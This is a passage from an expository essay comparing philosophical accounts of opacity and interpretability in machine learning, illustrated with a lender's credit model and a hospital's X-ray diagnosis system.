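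Splitting opacity by source is difficult because one case often fits several sources equally well. Before Nanda and colleagues decoded the addition network, someone could have blamed its complexity, its unfamiliar representation of numbers as rotations, or the lack of a suitable tool. Fourier analysis solved the problem under all three descriptions, so choosing the right one wouldn't have helped anyone find the solution. "Missing tools" is an especially broad category, since it covers almost any system that people only later came to understand. Mann and colleagues acknowledge that their sources overlap and say that how they interact still needs to be studied.

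They also leave link opacity off their list of sources because they regard it as a consequence of complexity and foreign representation. This is a mistake if link opacity is the same as Sullivan's link uncertainty, as they suggest. The lender's formula is neither complex nor foreign, but people can still lack evidence that it fits today's borrowers. Similarly, the committee could have a complete translation of the network and still not know how well the network works on the hospital's own patients.

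### Starting from the need to justify decisions

Müller argues that people mind about opacity because they expect one another to justify what they do. A customer who asks why a bank turned down a credit card application, for example, wants a reason as well as a cause. Müller uses the GDPR as a guide to the justifications people can demand. The most important demands for his argument are for informed consent to the use of one's data and for an explanation of decisions.

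Opacity is shallow when the person affected doesn't know how a system reached its decision, but the institution that uses the system could find out. Müller considers this a matter of power. In standard opacity, the experts don't know either, even after investigating. Müller thinks Burrell's remark about people on the receiving end of an algorithm describes only the shallow kind. This is true of the remark, but Burrell's classification also includes a mismatch that affects experts.

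Deep opacity concerns what people could find out from data. Suppose the lender publishes its loan records without names, but with each borrower's postcode, year of birth and missed payments. If only one borrower in a postcode was born in 1931, a neighbour who knows her age can look up how often she missed a payment. The lender can check for rows like this before it publishes. But it can't know what people could work out by combining its records with other data or using methods not yet invented. So it can't promise borrowers that the records are anonymous, and borrowers can't give fully informed consent.

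One of the remedies Müller discusses is to add noise when collecting the data, a method called local differential privacy. Suppose the lender wants to know what share of its customers have ever defaulted on a loan elsewhere. Each customer secretly tosses a coin. Those who get heads answer truthfully, and those who get tails toss again and say yes or no according to the second toss. If the true share is q, the expected share of yeses is

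0.5q + 0.25

If 35% of customers say yes, the lender can estimate q as (0.35 − 0.25)/0.5, or 20%. It never learns whether a particular customer has defaulted, because anyone who said yes may have done so because of the coin.

This is a sensible way to protect customers, but it doesn't make any model easier to understand. Müller's names suggest three degrees of the same thing, but deep opacity is a different kind of problem. If the lender prints its formula on every letter, the formula has neither shallow nor standard opacity, but the customer records are as deeply opaque as before. The refused applicant didn't think to ask what else somebody could find out about them from their file, which is a good question, but about the file rather than the model.

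With Müller's terms, the doctor could split the sentence into two claims. The first is that the system has standard opacity, because even the company's engineers can't give the reasons for a diagnosis. The second is a warning that nobody knows what others may one day learn about patients from the X-rays the company stores.

### One word for many difficulties, or for one

Beisbart sees two ways to clarify the word. People could use it as an umbrella term for all the difficulties of gaining various kinds of knowledge about machine learning, or they could keep it for one more specific problem that does a lot to explain those difficulties. Beisbart compares complaints about opacity to symptoms. The first use would be like that of "fever", which covers a symptom many illnesses share, and the second like that of "malaria", which names one illness that causes fever.

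If the word is used as an umbrella term, the doctor's sentence means something like "There are things about this system that we want to know and find hard to learn." This is true, but the committee can't act on it until someone says what those things are. An umbrella term also makes a poor premise, as in the argument that nobody can trust an opaque network.

With the narrower use, the sentence could become "Nobody has a higher-level description of what this network does with an X-ray," which is specific enough for an engineer to dispute. But somebody has to choose which problem gets the name, and this is hard because Beisbart's own diagnosis finds more than one partial cause. Humphreys's problem, steps that people can't follow, would be another candidate. Whatever the choice, people who meant the other problems would have to give up a word they have used for years.

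Keeping "opacity" as an umbrella term is probably more realistic, because nobody can stop judges and journalists from calling secret systems opaque. The broad term does no harm in a book title or a search query, but in an argument writers need to replace it with a more specific one.

### Giving up the word

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan disputes the widespread belief that machine learning has an important black box problem. Her main target is "interpretability" and related words, but the argument applies equally to "opacity", which people often define as a lack of interpretability. It goes roughly like this:

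1. "Interpretable" and similar words have no precise meaning when people apply them to algorithms.
2. So nobody can tell whether a technical property, such as having few parameters, really amounts to interpretability.
3. In many cases, people want interpretability only as a means to something else, such as justified decisions or freedom from discrimination.
4. They can pursue those ends without interpreting the algorithm.
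5. So they should discuss the ends instead, where possible.

The first premise is a fair description of the general words. People often define "interpretable" as "understandable to humans", but Beisbart and Räz agree with Krishnan that this definition helps little until someone explains what understanding is. People also fail to specify whether they want to understand the prediction, the workings of the model or the justification for the result. According to Pedeferri (2021), in a summary also called *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan compares giving a causal account of a network to describing how your neurons are firing when someone asks you to defend an answer.

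However, the premise isn't true of every term in the field. Lipton's "simulatability" has a fairly clear meaning, and anyone can use it to argue that a formula with 10,000 terms isn't simulatable. The second step therefore follows only for people who use only the general words.

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, treat the confusion as a reason to define the terms better. They think researchers equivocate between "explainable", "understandable" and "interpretable". In their vocabulary, a letter that lists 10,000 contributions makes a refusal explainable, though perhaps not understandable. Interpreting the letter's explanation means turning it into one that people understand better, perhaps by grouping the contributions under income, debts and payment history. Beisbart and Räz find this rather stipulative. They point out that researchers who want to make a network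 interpretable are usually trying to understand the network itself, rather than to improve an explanation they already have.

The third and fourth premises hold in many cases. The lender can test its model for discrimination without anyone reading it. Krishnan objects that people who take the usual approach mistake "one possible solution" for the problem itself and so overlook other solutions.

But a means that serves many ends is more convenient than the argument implies. Beisbart and Räz compare interpretability to money. A family could in principle discuss only food, rent and shoes, and never mention money, but budgeting would be difficult. Money is especially useful for unforeseen needs, and so is an interpretable model. The pneumonia researchers of the 1990s couldn't have replaced interpretability with a list of tests, because they didn't know what to test for.

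Krishnan's recommendation is milder than her title. She limits it to cases where it can be followed, and Pedeferri quotes her as writing that the paper "does not make a decisive case for the abandonment of the concepts".

Her advice works well in the hospital. The doctor would say, "Nobody has shown that this system is as accurate for our patients as it was for others, and we couldn't justify a treatment to a patient by citing it." The committee could then order a trial. But if the trial went badly, the company's engineers would want to know what in the input the network relies on, and they would need a word for that.

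### Defining everything through understanding

Fleisher thinks that the vocabulary can be saved if all of it rests on one concept. "Transparent" alone has at least three uses. It can mean the opposite of opaque, it can describe models that are readable from the start, and it can mean that a company has made its code public. Fleisher replaces these uses with definitions in terms of understanding:

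- A model is interpretable, or transparent, to a person if and only if that person can understand it to a sufficient degree.
- A model is explainable to a person if and only if it comes with a post hoc method whose output puts the person in a position to understand why the model made its decision.

The definitions cover all three of Burrell's forms of opacity, since each of them leaves somebody unable to understand a model.

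Under these definitions, people who disagree about whether a model is transparent may both be right. The lender's formula can be transparent to an accountant but not to an applicant who can't read algebra. A published network with trillions of weights wouldn't be transparent to either of them, so companies at least couldn't call a system transparent just because they had put it online.

The weak point is the account of understanding. Fleisher says that accepting and being able to use information about causal patterns is sufficient for understanding, but leaves open that people might achieve it in other ways. That is enough for Fleisher's main purpose, defending post hoc explanations, where the aim is to show that somebody does understand. But to call a system opaque is to say that somebody doesn't understand it, and a sufficient condition can't establish that. A radiologist who can't use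 any causal explanation of the network's diagnoses fails to meet Fleisher's condition but might still understand the network in some other way. To rule this out, we need to know what understanding requires, and Fleisher notes that philosophers disagree about its nature.

Researchers also have to choose which kind of understanding they mean. Fleisher concentrates on understanding why something is so. Beisbart and Räz suggest that interpretability may be about understanding a whole subject, since people also ask other kinds of questions about a model. An engineer who knows why a network flagged one X-ray may not know how the network works in general.

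Fleisher's version of the doctor's sentence would be "Our radiologists can't understand this system well enough to work with it." The committee would then have to ask how well the radiologists need to understand it. To answer that, it needs to know what they will do with the system.

### Who needs to know, and what for

Carlos Zednik makes this the starting point in *Solving the Black Box Problem*. He borrows a list of six roles that people can have in relation to a machine-learning system, and applies it to a bank's program for assessing the risk of a loan. Each role requires different knowledge:

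- The clerk who operates the program has to know, for example, that it expects dates with the year first.
- The employee who makes the decision has to know that a score of 0.794 means a high risk.
- The applicant needs to know which factors contributed to the decision.
- Earlier customers, whose records the bank used for training, need to know what personal data it holds about them.
- A regulator needs to know whether the program has learned to associate a foreign birthplace with risk.
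- The engineers who maintain it need to know which internal quantities to change when something goes wrong.

The program is opaque to any of these people who lack the knowledge their role requires. Only the engineers need to know much about what happens inside it. Zednik says that for several of the others, making a system transparent means "looking out" at the world it describes. He illustrates this with a well-known, probably apocryphal story about a network that learned to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones. The photographs showed all the friendly tanks in sunshine and all the enemy tanks under cloud, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. An officer deciding whether to fire needs to know that the network is responding to the weather, but doesn't need to know its weights.

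A person's role is a good first guess at what they need, but not a conclusive one. Zednik thinks applicants are entitled to know which factors mattered but not how the program calculates the result, because the calculation is the company's property. But CK, the Austrian woman who couldn't get a phone contract, would also have needed the calculation to check what the company told her.

*From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* (Räz 2024) separates what somebody wants explained from what the explanation draws on. This distinction helps describe CK's problem. She wanted one result explained and had no interest in the model for its own sake, but a good explanation might still have to draw on the model, or even on how the company trained it. Many people who say that the public doesn't care about the inner workings of algorithms have noticed this lack of interest, but not that explaining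 a result may depend on those workings.

Grote starts from purposes instead of roles. Doctors already rely on many things they can't explain, including how some drugs work and how an ultrasound machine makes its pictures. In Grote's view, opacity is a problem only when it prevents people from achieving their purposes. For medical AI, the most important purposes are making sure a system works outside its training conditions and helping doctors and machines make good decisions together.

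The first purpose is at risk because networks easily learn shortcuts. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee examined networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many of these networks relied on features such as text on the image, its edges or the position of the patient's shoulders. Grote says developers don't strictly need to understand a network to prevent this. They could train it on much larger and more varied data, or remove the misleading details beforehand. But privacy rules make medical data hard to collect, and there are usually too many misleading details to remove them all, so it helps to know which features a network uses.

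The second purpose depends on when doctors should overrule the machine. A doctor who doesn't know what a diagnosis is based on can't tell whether it conflicts with medical knowledge, and junior doctors tend to defer to the machine anyway. Grote thinks explanations of individual outputs would overburden patients, though, and that they would do better with general information about what the system does, either on a consent form or from their doctor. Zednik would probably want to tell patients which factors mattered in their own case.

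In Grote's terms, the doctor would say, "We don't know which features this system uses, so we can't tell whether it will work with our X-ray machines or when we should overrule it." This version is the longest so far and probably the most helpful. The committee learns what the hospital doesn't know and why that matters, and can ask for evidence on each point. Zednik would also specify who lacks which knowledge. For example, the radiologists need to know which features matter, and the company's engineers also need to know how to change them.

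All accounts of this kind risk making opacity too easy to remove. If the person who asks for an explanation also decides what counts as a good one, a company can make its system transparent by finding customers who are easily satisfied. Räz calls this radical context dependence and thinks it would trivialise explanation. He answers that context may determine the question but not whether an answer is correct. Suppose the refused applicant asks which small changes to the application would have reversed the decision. Another applicant might have asked something else, but the correct answer to this question depends on where the boundary between approval and refusal lies in the lender's model. Beisbart and Räz say much the same about interpretability in general.

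Neither Zednik nor Grote needs the radical version. A hospital's purposes can determine what it should find out, such as whether the network relies on the text in the corner of the X-ray. But whether the network relies on that text doesn't depend on whether the committee is satisfied with the salesman's answer.
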